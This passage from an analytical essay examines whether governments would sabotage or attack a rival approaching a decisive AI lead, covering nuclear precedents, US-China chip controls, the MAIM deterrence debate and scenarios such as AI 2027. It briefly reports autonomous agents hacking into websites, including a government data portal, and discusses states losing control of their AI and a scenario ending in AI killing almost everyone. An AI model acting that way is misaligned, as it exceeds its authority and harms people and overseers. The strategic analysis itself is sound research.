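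More importantly for AI, the study concerns targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show that a state would ignore the threat of retaliation from the United States or China. Attacks on nuclear-armed states' facilities are almost unknown. In one case, during the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, and missed.

Every attack that Fuhrmann counts against a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic country. This is another way the usual AI scenario differs from the precedents, because the target would be a democracy if the United States were ahead in AI. An American attack on a Chinese programme would fit the pattern better, except that China has nuclear weapons.

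In another cross-national study, Sobek, Foster and Robison examined how nuclear weapons programmes relate to the start of militarised conflict. They expected a rival to use the years before a programme was complete to settle its grievances, by force if necessary, and the results confirmed this. It is still hard to say how much of the conflict the programmes caused, because states in dangerous regions are more likely to want a bomb.

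*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), a theoretical study, has the most direct bearing on recognition. It starts from the observation that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that a state chooses to begin, rather than from economic growth, which it can't easily control. If everyone can see the choice, peace prevails because the threat of a preventive war deters the state from starting. If a programme can stay hidden, the state may hope to reveal a finished weapon when it is too late for its rival to respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

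A state has more reason to build a weapon when its rival is less likely to detect the programme. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a finished weapon is worth 5 to the state, the programme costs 1, and an attack would do 10 in damage. If the rival would detect and attack every programme, the state would only lose by building, so it doesn't try. If the rival would detect only one programme in five, building is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 − 1, or 1, and the state is tempted. Building is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about 27 per cent. Below that level, a rival whose intelligence services find no programme can't be confident that none exists.

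The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits this reasoning. The American government treated the lack of firm evidence as a sign of concealment, but inspectors later found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

Debs and Monteiro's argument supports openness about AI only up to a point. In their peaceful case, a state holds back because it expects an attack if it doesn't. The threat of attack is much less believable between the United States and China than it was between Israel and Iraq. Openness might then let Beijing watch an American lead grow without giving Washington any reason to stop.

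### How AI differs from a bomb programme

Civilian use offers a facility only limited protection from attack. Osirak was technically a civilian reactor, and the Iranian power station that Iraq bombed in the 1980s was meant to produce electricity. Military use is harder to identify in a data centre than in a reactor, which has only a few recognisable routes to a bomb. The same data centre might train a hacking system and answer questions about tax returns on the same day, and its customers might include the attacker's own companies.

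Private developers complicate matters further. The governments of Iraq and Syria owned the reactors that Israel destroyed, so threatening those governments meant threatening the people who could stop the work. Beijing could threaten Washington over an AI programme that the American government neither runs nor fully understands. Companies can also cause incidents that no government ordered. In 2026, OpenAI admitted that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If such agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident.

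Software is also easy to copy. Israel delayed Iraq's nuclear program by destroying one reactor, but a laboratory can keep copies of a model's weights in several countries. An attacker could still destroy the chips needed to run millions of copies, so bombing might slow an intelligence explosion even if the model that started it survived.

The effects of a nuclear weapon are well understood, and other states can detect a test. In 1949, the Americans learned from radioactive dust that their nuclear monopoly was over. There is no similar signal for AI, and its military effects are much harder to predict.

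Finally, both leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons. Judging by the nuclear cases, this matters more than the other differences and makes an open attack less likely, though it does less to deter covert ones. Because AI is privately owned and easy to copy, attacks are less useful, but it is also harder for a rival to be sure that anyone has the programme under control.

### What Washington has tried to prevent

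The United States has openly aimed to stay ahead since at least September 2022. Earlier policy was to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that month Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

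The Trump administration has kept the aim and stated it more forcefully. Its July 2025 AI plan was titled *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as proclaiming in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will continue to lead. Taken literally, the slogan is very close to the first premise of the recognition argument.

The administration's chip policy suggests a less absolute view. Trump let Nvidia sell the H200 to China for a quarter of the proceeds. Analysts quoted in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) warned that such sales threatened a key American advantage. Trump has also suggested selling China the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A government that thought a lead of a few months would decide its survival would be very unlikely to sell its rival better chips for a share of the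 revenue.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

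China has mostly responded with trade measures of its own. In December 2024, a day after an earlier round of chip controls, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in chips and weapons. It objected to the November 2026 rule in milder terms, saying it was "strongly dissatisfied" and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. It has also bought few H200s, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, because it is trying to build its own chips.

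CNAS accuses Chinese companies of reducing the gap in another way, through a hostile form of distillation in which they gain unauthorised access to American models to copy their abilities. If the accusation is right, China has been choosing to catch up by theft, as the argument would predict for a state that still thinks it can close the gap.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the May meeting, analysts at CNAS urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi. The best-documented result was a Board of Trade, which the two countries set up afterwards.

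The September meeting produced more on AI. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with a session in November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which nearly match, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese one uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed on Trump's term. A later reader could take "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to mean that the two governments had agreed that superintelligence was coming.

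Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. The public texts are vague about the line's purpose. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A line meant for accidents would not necessarily help when one state fears that the other is about to gain a decisive lead. If Chinese officials thought an American laboratory was weeks from superintelligence, they could call Washington, but nothing in the arrangement obliges American officials to tell them the truth or slow down.

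Bessent said the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese account only partly supports Bessent's. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which does not specifically mention military operations. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding may extend that agreement.

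None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI regulation at the same summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

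Kyle Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve such talks. He also thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right about Trump, the recent calm depends partly on Trump's confidence that America is ahead. Trump or the next president might be much less relaxed if a Chinese model clearly beat the best American ones.

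### Whether this is crisis behaviour

The known actions of both governments are ordinary competition by the definition used here. Neither has issued an ultimatum over AI, mobilised forces because of it or openly attacked the other's laboratories. The CNAS report that discussed bombing data centres came from a think tank, and the furious reply to it was a newspaper commentary.

Export controls are the closest to an exception. Like a preventive attack, they are meant to stop a future shift in power. They are also imposed by the state that is ahead, which is the state more likely to use force according to the RAND analysis. But they destroy nothing, both sides can bargain over them, and the United States has loosened them in exchange for money. They would be closer to crisis behaviour if the United States used them to demand that China end its AI programme by a certain date.

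Controls can also frighten their target into drastic action. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil to restrain its expansion in Asia, and Japan went to war within months, before its stocks ran out. Chip controls have not had this effect on China. It can still make weaker chips, smuggle better ones and rent others abroad, although the November rule makes renting harder.

The absence of an attack is weak evidence against the recognition argument because the argument predicts an attack only after a state has recognised a rival's approaching lead. Suppose someone thinks the argument has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and that if it is right, a government that recognises such a lead will attack in 80 per cent of cases. If there was only a 5 per cent chance that any government had recognised one by late 2026, peace was almost certain whether or not the argument is right, so it should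 lower their confidence in the argument only to about 49 per cent. If that chance had been 90 per cent, the same peace would lower their confidence to about 22 per cent.

The lower chance of recognition seems much closer to the truth. The best American and Chinese models appear to be months apart, China has no visible Manhattan Project for AGI, and the United States has been allowing chip sales to China. Peace so far is therefore not evidence that nuclear deterrence has restrained a frightened government in an AI race, because there may not have been a frightened government to restrain.

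A covert attack might also have gone unnoticed. The operators at Natanz spent months replacing broken centrifuges before anyone outside found Stuxnet. If a government had already corrupted a rival's training run, the laboratory might have blamed a bug, and the public record of 2026 could look the same as it does now.

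## Mutual sabotage as deterrence

Sabotage that nobody notices may slow a rival's AI programme, but it can't deter a rival that doesn't know about the threat. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed making the threat of sabotage known, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They argue that no great power will start an AI project to dominate its rivals if it knows that those rivals would disable the project.

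The policy relies on the fifth premise of the recognition argument, that the trailing state has an attack that could work. But to deter a rival, the attack must be more likely to succeed than the argument requires. A desperate government might try cheap sabotage with a 5 per cent chance of success, but no rival would give up superintelligence to avoid that risk.

### The default and the policy

Hendrycks and colleagues make a prediction and a recommendation. They predict that MAIM is already the default among AI powers, without the need for a treaty. A rival that builds a superintelligence may use it against other states, or may lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect other states to disable the project rather than wait, which they can do because leading AI projects depend on enormous data centres.

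*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make this default form of deterrence more orderly by responding to a threatening project in steps. They would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and, finally, wider hostilities. This gives the target a chance to back down at each step and lets the attacker find out whether a mild step is enough.

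Governments would also tell each other which projects they considered dangerous and build data centres away from cities. They would develop ways to check what a data centre is doing, so that nobody attacked one that only ran a chatbot. They would leave their own AI projects vulnerable enough for rivals to disrupt.

Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal blurs its prediction with its recommendation. A defender of the proposal agreed, in a reply below the article, that the proposal could have been clearer. On his reading, the prediction is that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and that states have reason to exploit this. The recommendation is to keep the projects vulnerable as technology changes. For example, if laboratories could one day train their models on chips scattered across a continent, states might agree to keep the chips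 together anyway.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, challenges this prediction by asking why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen states use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. The public record to late 2026 contains no such case. The claim looks wrong if "default" describes how states behave now, but it is untested if the word describes what they would do about an unmistakable bid for dominance.

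### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. The two differ in at least four ways.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that looks like a bid for dominance |
| Whether the other side can see the trigger | Usually, within minutes | Only through spying, inspection or guesswork |
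| Whether the response works | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| Whether the target can survive it | Not as a functioning country | Yes, and it can probably rebuild the project |

Nuclear deterrence allows a state to build missiles and threatens retaliation only if it fires them, which no state does routinely. MAIM would punish a state for building the technology, even though companies do very similar work every day to make money. Wildeford and Delaney point out that launching missiles at a data centre currently seems outrageous, while training a model in one seems normal. For MAIM to hold, governments would have to start treating some training runs as acts of war.

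Nuclear deterrence also relies on weapons that survive a first strike, such as submarine-launched missiles, which can be fired even after a country has lost the war. A saboteur, by contrast, has to act before the rival's project succeeds, because a superintelligence might be able to block any later attack. Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, concluded that whichever side reached superintelligence before being hit could nullify the other's threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses Cold War logic because it needs both sides to be ready to strike first.

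Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid. They describe MAIM as pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb, though by the definitions used here it would usually be preventive. A state disables a dangerous project when it sees one, rather than waiting to be attacked, so it doesn't need forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. The victim doesn't have to know who was responsible, since the risk of losing the project deters it either way. And MAIM has to last only some years, until states can agree on something better.

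This answers part of the criticism, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to fund it, whoever causes the failure. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Secret sabotage can slow a project, but it doesn't work as a warning if the rival doesn't know who did it or thinks a bug caused the damage.

The Iranian comparison is also less encouraging than they suggest. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and years of sabotage and bombing led to a larger war.

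One of the dangers that MAIM is meant to prevent is a state losing control of its own AI. In the 2026 essay *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist who served on Nathan Sears's dissertation committee doubts that nuclear theory applies to AI and asks whether an AI could be deterred. MAIM doesn't require deterring an AI, because rivals threaten the state that builds it, but this can work only while that state still controls the AI.

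### What sabotage could achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy targets. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings so large and hot that moving it underground would be hard. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. A laboratory could protect itself, but doing so would take time and money away from its research.

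MIRI agrees that states could damage a rival's AI project but doubts that they could stop it. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. The chips belong to different companies and aren't all alike, so an attacker would struggle to disable enough of them before their owners reacted. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's critique reports that, in the war games its author knows of, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both AI programmes without halting either.

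Sabotage might matter even if the model kept working. Delaney suggests that if China tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might not dare to use the model for sensitive military work, and so would lose much of the advantage that China feared. But American engineers might find the tampering or decide that China was bluffing, and China would have trouble finding out whether they had.

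Sabotage can also put the rival in the lead. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and Chinese sabotage sets it back by six. If China keeps working at full speed, China is then three months ahead, and the United States has the same fear China had before. Sabotage would restore a balance only if China slowed down too. Delaney thinks a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI. If it attacked and kept racing, he expects the United States to escalate.

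Losing the project may also be too small a penalty to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observed that a state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well pursue the project.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and a bid for it costs 5. If sabotage stops nine bids in ten, a bid is still worth 10 on average, twice its cost. Sabotage would have to stop more than 95 per cent of bids to make trying pointless. If every bid also brought a punishment that did 20 in damage, such as attacks on other industries, that threshold would fall to 75 per cent.

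MIRI uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable. MIRI fears that sabotage can't stop a determined state from building superintelligence, in which case the threat would have to include punishment, which would raise the risk of war. It acknowledges that a cautious government might still decide against trying, even if the expected benefits justified the attempt, because it could lose an enormous investment.

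Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every bid. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and it may choose safer research methods if its rivals threaten the riskiest ones most severely. In the example, if protection raised the cost of a bid from 5 to 12, a bid worth 10 would no longer be worthwhile. But if protection also cut the attacker's success rate from 90 to 80 per cent, the bid would be worth 20, and the state would still make it. So the reply holds only if protection is expensive and does little to prevent sabotage, which may be true of data centres in 2026 but could change.

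### Where to draw the red line

A red line is a limit that a state tells its rival not to cross. According to MIRI, it works only if the rival must cross it to do what the state wants to prevent, the state can see when the rival crosses it, and both understand where it is. For MAIM, Hendrycks proposes a line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no people involved.

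MIRI objects that a line drawn at the point where AIs do all the research comes at the last possible moment. A rival may then have very little time before those AIs produce something it can't resist. But an earlier line would catch a lot of harmless work, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research.

In a hypothetical example of the difficulty, a country has twenty large AI projects, one of which will become a bid for superintelligence. A foreign government needs three months to notice that a project has crossed its red line, decide what to do and sabotage the project.

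| Red line | Projects that cross it | Time left before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | 20 | 24 months |
| AI does half of the research | 8 | 8 months |
| AI does all of the research | 1 | 2 months |

If the government acts at the last line, it picks the right target but reaches it a month too late. If it acts at the middle line, it has five months to spare but must threaten eight projects to stop one. If it acts at the first line, it has two years but comes into conflict with its rival's whole AI industry.

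If the government could react in six weeks, the last line would be usable, but the government would have to give up some of the time in which it might discover a mistake. The last line would also be usable if research by AIs took a year to produce a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this, saying that most projections put it at months to years rather than the days or weeks that some critics fear. But "months to years" covers both cases in the example, since two months would be too short and two years would be ample.

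Even if everyone agreed on the line, a rival could approach it gradually. The share of research done by AI might rise from 80 to 85 per cent, then to 90, with no single step alarming enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. A laboratory that kept a few people to sign off on the AIs' decisions could also deny that it had crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States has never said precisely how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a military response, yet no one has taken the grid down. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its jets shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever fire.

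Vague lines can therefore deter. The examples are easier than the AI case, though, because pilots know when they are approaching a border, and a blackout is obvious. An AI laboratory might cross a vague line without knowing it, and the government that drew the line might not find out.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections would eventually let states enforce earlier and more precise limits. In the original proposal, states threaten sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections a state can't see what it is threatening to punish. To get inspections, the state might have to threaten AI projects it has no particular reason to suspect, or targets unrelated to AI. The proposal may not be entirely circular, because spies could provide enough evidence for a first demand. But the weaker that evidence is, the more the demand will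 look like blackmail.

MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Other states can see factories and large data centres, and they would have years to respond. But countries would have to forgo or postpone much of what advanced AI could do for them. Governments would also have to stop projects already under way, because companies are building data centres on a very large scale.

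### Threatening a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that the target could deter the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who planned to disable an American AI project would have to take that threat seriously, and they might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war.

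Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same fact for the opposite purpose, citing American generals' warnings about nuclear retaliation as evidence that an imprecise threat can work. But if those warnings have protected the power grid, they should also help to protect American data centres, which makes China's threat to sabotage the data centres less believable. The example supports their view of red lines but weakens their case for MAIM.

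China's threat of sabotage is more believable if China starts with something small. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, but each can behave in a way that makes an accident more likely. Kluth thinks the AI race is more like this contest of nerve than like stable deterrence.

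A ladder of sabotage would work in a similar way. China couldn't plausibly threaten nuclear war over one training run, but it could take a small step that made such a war more likely. If each step had a 3 per cent chance of starting a wider war, the first would seem tolerable, but five would carry a total risk of about 14 per cent. Some steps would be much riskier than others. Delaney notes that the United States would apparently have no way to tell whether long-range Chinese missiles heading for its data centres carried nuclear warheads.

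Norms might change in MAIM's favour. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage as they realise what superintelligence could do, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. RAND researchers object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total power is the aggression and the sabotage is self-defence. They may be right about the ethics, but the target has to see it the same way, and an American government that believed its AI project was defensive would regard an attack on it as unprovoked.

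### A hair trigger

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worried most that MAIM would keep both governments on edge. Because neither would know when the other was about to become dangerous, each would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes how this could go wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model design that needed few chips and do nothing until it was too late. Each government would know that the other could make these mistakes. An American president who thought a false alarm was about to lead China to attack might attack first.

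Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. They argue that governments would misread each other even without MAIM, and would be more likely to overreact without agreed steps or regular talks. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a calm world, but it supports the talks and inspections better than it supports the threat. Governments could hold talks without threatening sabotage, or adopt the threat and ignore the rest. Adopting only the threat seems easier, since a military can prepare a cyberattack by itself but needs its rival's consent for inspections.

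Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller all recommend that the United States harden its data centres to remove the temptation to attack them. But Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its AI projects while rejecting inspections and talks, its rivals will have ample proof of its hostile intentions. If the United States took the advice to harden while Beijing believed in MAIM, it could provoke the attack it was trying to prevent.

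*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that MAIM also needs laboratories that can keep out criminals but not rival governments. AI might make that balance harder to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour deterrence over racing, warn that better surveillance and stronger defences could make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, a situation both writers consider dangerously unstable.

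The threat of sabotage also doesn't deter every state equally. Russia's AI industry is weak, so Russia would lose little if a rival sabotaged it, and it has less hope than China of catching up. Delaney thinks Russia may therefore have more reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say a country like Russia might prefer preventive war if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt their development. An agreement between the United States and China about acceptable AI research might not satisfy Russia.

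### Delaney's three steps

After writing the critique with Wildeford, Delaney assessed the argument for MAIM on his own and assigned a number to each step. He assumes the United States is ahead, though the same reasoning applies if China is.

His first premise, which he considers 70 per cent likely, is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.

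The second is that China, believing this, will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. He gives this a probability of about 60 per cent. He argues that states value their sovereignty above almost everything and that China would not trust American promises to respect it. But China might fear escalation, or might expect to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. Chinese leaders might also find an attack too great a break with past policy. A war over Taiwan would make an attack easier, since the two countries would already be fighting.

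The third premise is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war, and Delaney again puts the probability at about 60 per cent. The American public has little interest in dominating China and a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war. But leaders might think that giving in would look weak. They might also dismiss the threat, because China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, or they might continue the work in protected sites.

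Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives about 25 per cent. Delaney calls the premises largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require independence, because each figure already assumes that the previous premises are true. His numbers imply four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose nearly all its power | 30 per cent |
| China expects it but doesn't delay the United States by six months | 28 per cent |
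| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 17 per cent |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25 per cent |

Delaney thinks each step is more likely than not, but his estimates give the whole sequence only a one-in-four chance. Someone would have to be about 80 per cent sure of each step to think the sequence slightly more likely than not. The overall figure also doesn't show the risk of war. In his table, if China attacks effectively, there is a two-in-five chance that the United States will keep going, which could lead to war.

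Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But his definition of the second premise already includes that delay, so the chance of a delay should be about 42 per cent, whether or not the United States backs down. However, the definition counts only delays caused by attacks. If the threat deterred Washington from ever making a bid, China would have no reason to attack, and the second premise would be false even though MAIM had succeeded. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race, or not to race visibly, for this reason, but his figures don't measure how likely that is.

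Whether anyone should want MAIM to succeed is a separate question. Delaney compares a nuclear war that begins with sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks researchers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear war to ruin humanity's long-term future may not. They would disagree about whether to harden data centres, but Delaney thinks both should fund verification research, because a government that could check its rival's data centres would have less reason to attack them on a guess.

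## Scenarios, war games and models of the AI race

As far as the public record shows, no government has yet concluded that a rival was close to a decisive lead in AI, so researchers have had to imagine how one would respond. Some write scenarios, which are detailed stories about the future. Others run war games, in which people play governments, or build mathematical models. In each case, they must decide what each government knows about its rival and when it finds out.

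### How two governments wake up in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, the leading American and Chinese AI companies are the fictional OpenBrain and DeepCent.

"AI 2027" imagines that China's leaders recognise in mid-2026 that they are behind in the race. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its leading AI company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American leader, OpenBrain. The General Secretary distrusts software companies, but he starts to nationalise AI research and gather the country's chips at a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. His spies could steal OpenBrain's best model immediately, but OpenBrain would then tighten its security, so they have to decide whether to wait for a better one.

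The US government is slower to recognise what is happening. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a new model, Agent-2, that is almost as good as the best human hackers. One official suggests nationalising the company, but others think it is too soon. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 the same month. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. The White House does not accept that an intelligence explosion is under way until August, when AI systems are plainly doing most of the research.

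Both governments then make contingency plans. If their lead shrinks, American officials intend to give OpenBrain other companies' chips and, if that isn't enough, to sabotage or bomb the Chinese site. Chinese leaders doubt that they could steal another model. They propose an arms control treaty, find the Americans unreceptive, and draw up plans to blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most of the American companies' chips.

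These plans follow from the scenario's assumptions. By September 2027 OpenBrain's systems make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace. China can't close the gap because it lacks chips, which is why Taiwan matters so much. Spies give each side a fairly good picture of the other's progress. China has also put so many of its chips in one place that bombing them is a serious option. If China had spread its chips over fifty sites, or the president had received two conflicting intelligence reports, the same officials might have made very different plans.

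Even so, the plans to bomb China and invade Taiwan are never carried out. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the Americans slow down, keep control of their AI and eventually reach a settlement with China. Neither ending includes a major war between the two countries. The first attack comes from the state that is ahead, in retaliation for a theft, and not from the state that fears being left behind. The story therefore fits the prediction that awareness leads to theft and sabotage better than the prediction that it leads to war. But it is not evidence for either, because its events are invented.

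In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, but by late 2026 there was no visible sign of this. Its authors had called 2027 the single most likely year for the main events, but they were not confident in it. In December 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. If the later date is right, China has about three more years to make its own chips and protect its nuclear forces. In the scenario, Chinese leaders consider acting against Taiwan because they don't have time to do either.

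### What players do with a warning

In a war game, players make the decisions rather than the author. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form role-playing game, and its developers gave it a fixed structure in 2019 at a workshop in Oxford. It usually has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China.

In 2024, the developers published lessons from 43 games. One lesson, reported in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), is that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers also found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

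This gives some support to the fourth premise, that a state would rather attack than wait. However, "sometimes" could mean two games or twenty, and the lessons come from the facilitators' experience of running the games. The facilitators also said their concern about military action had grown over the years. Players may have become more willing to attack because real AI had become more powerful. But players in 2024 could also have read many more essays predicting that governments would fight over AI, and acted out what they had read.

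RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, gives its players an unusually clear warning. The players advise the American president, and American intelligence agencies tell them that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

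The players still had to judge whether these technical claims were true. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and saw opportunities to give laboratories secret government data. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed up American progress, while those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The more aggressive responses would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

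The same warning therefore led to different advice, depending on what each player already believed. This counts against the idea that recognizing a rival's approaching lead is enough to make a government aggressive. But the scenario left time for milder measures to work, such as looser energy regulations, which would have been useless if the agencies had said that China was three weeks from AGI. Because every player advised Washington, the exercise could not show how Beijing would have responded to the advice.

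War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes several problems with war games in general. Organisers usually run a game only a few times and can't control many of the variables. Players bring biases from their own backgrounds. Games also give them a strong bias towards action, because someone who has given up a day to play a president will probably want to do something, even when a real president could wait for another report.

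The small number of runs is a serious problem by itself. If a game ended in an attack in two of its six runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate among players of that game would be from about 4 to 78 per cent. The rate for real governments could be quite different.

Because players are biased towards action, restraint in a game is more informative than aggression. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that real governments would attack in a certain situation. Suppose also that players attack in 95 per cent of games if real governments would attack, and in 70 per cent if they wouldn't. A game that ends in an attack should then raise the estimate only to about 25 per cent, while a game without one should lower it to 4 per cent.

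Organisers also set the players' goals. In "Optimal China", a version of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, the Chinese government was competent and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. One participant thought China should have been bolder and pushed harder for a deal early on. A Chinese team that cared only about American dominance would have had less reason to want that deal, so the result would be weak evidence of what the actual Chinese government would do. The project ran about 25 tabletop exercises before it wrote *AI 2027*, so those games and the scenario aren't independent evidence.

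### Planning for a rival on the cusp

*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from CNAS, is a guide to choices that governments might face rather than a game or a story. Jacob Stokes and his colleagues assume that AGI is imminent or already exists, then ask what the United States and China would do in each of four phases, which run from both still pursuing AGI to both having it. The recognition argument is mostly about the second phase, in which one state is about to reach AGI. The government in the opening case, which expects a rival's breakthrough within weeks, is in this phase.

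The United States appears to be ahead, but Stokes thinks China might overtake it with a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its work on robotics. The report recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI if that happens. It also calls for an exercise on "when and how" Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI.

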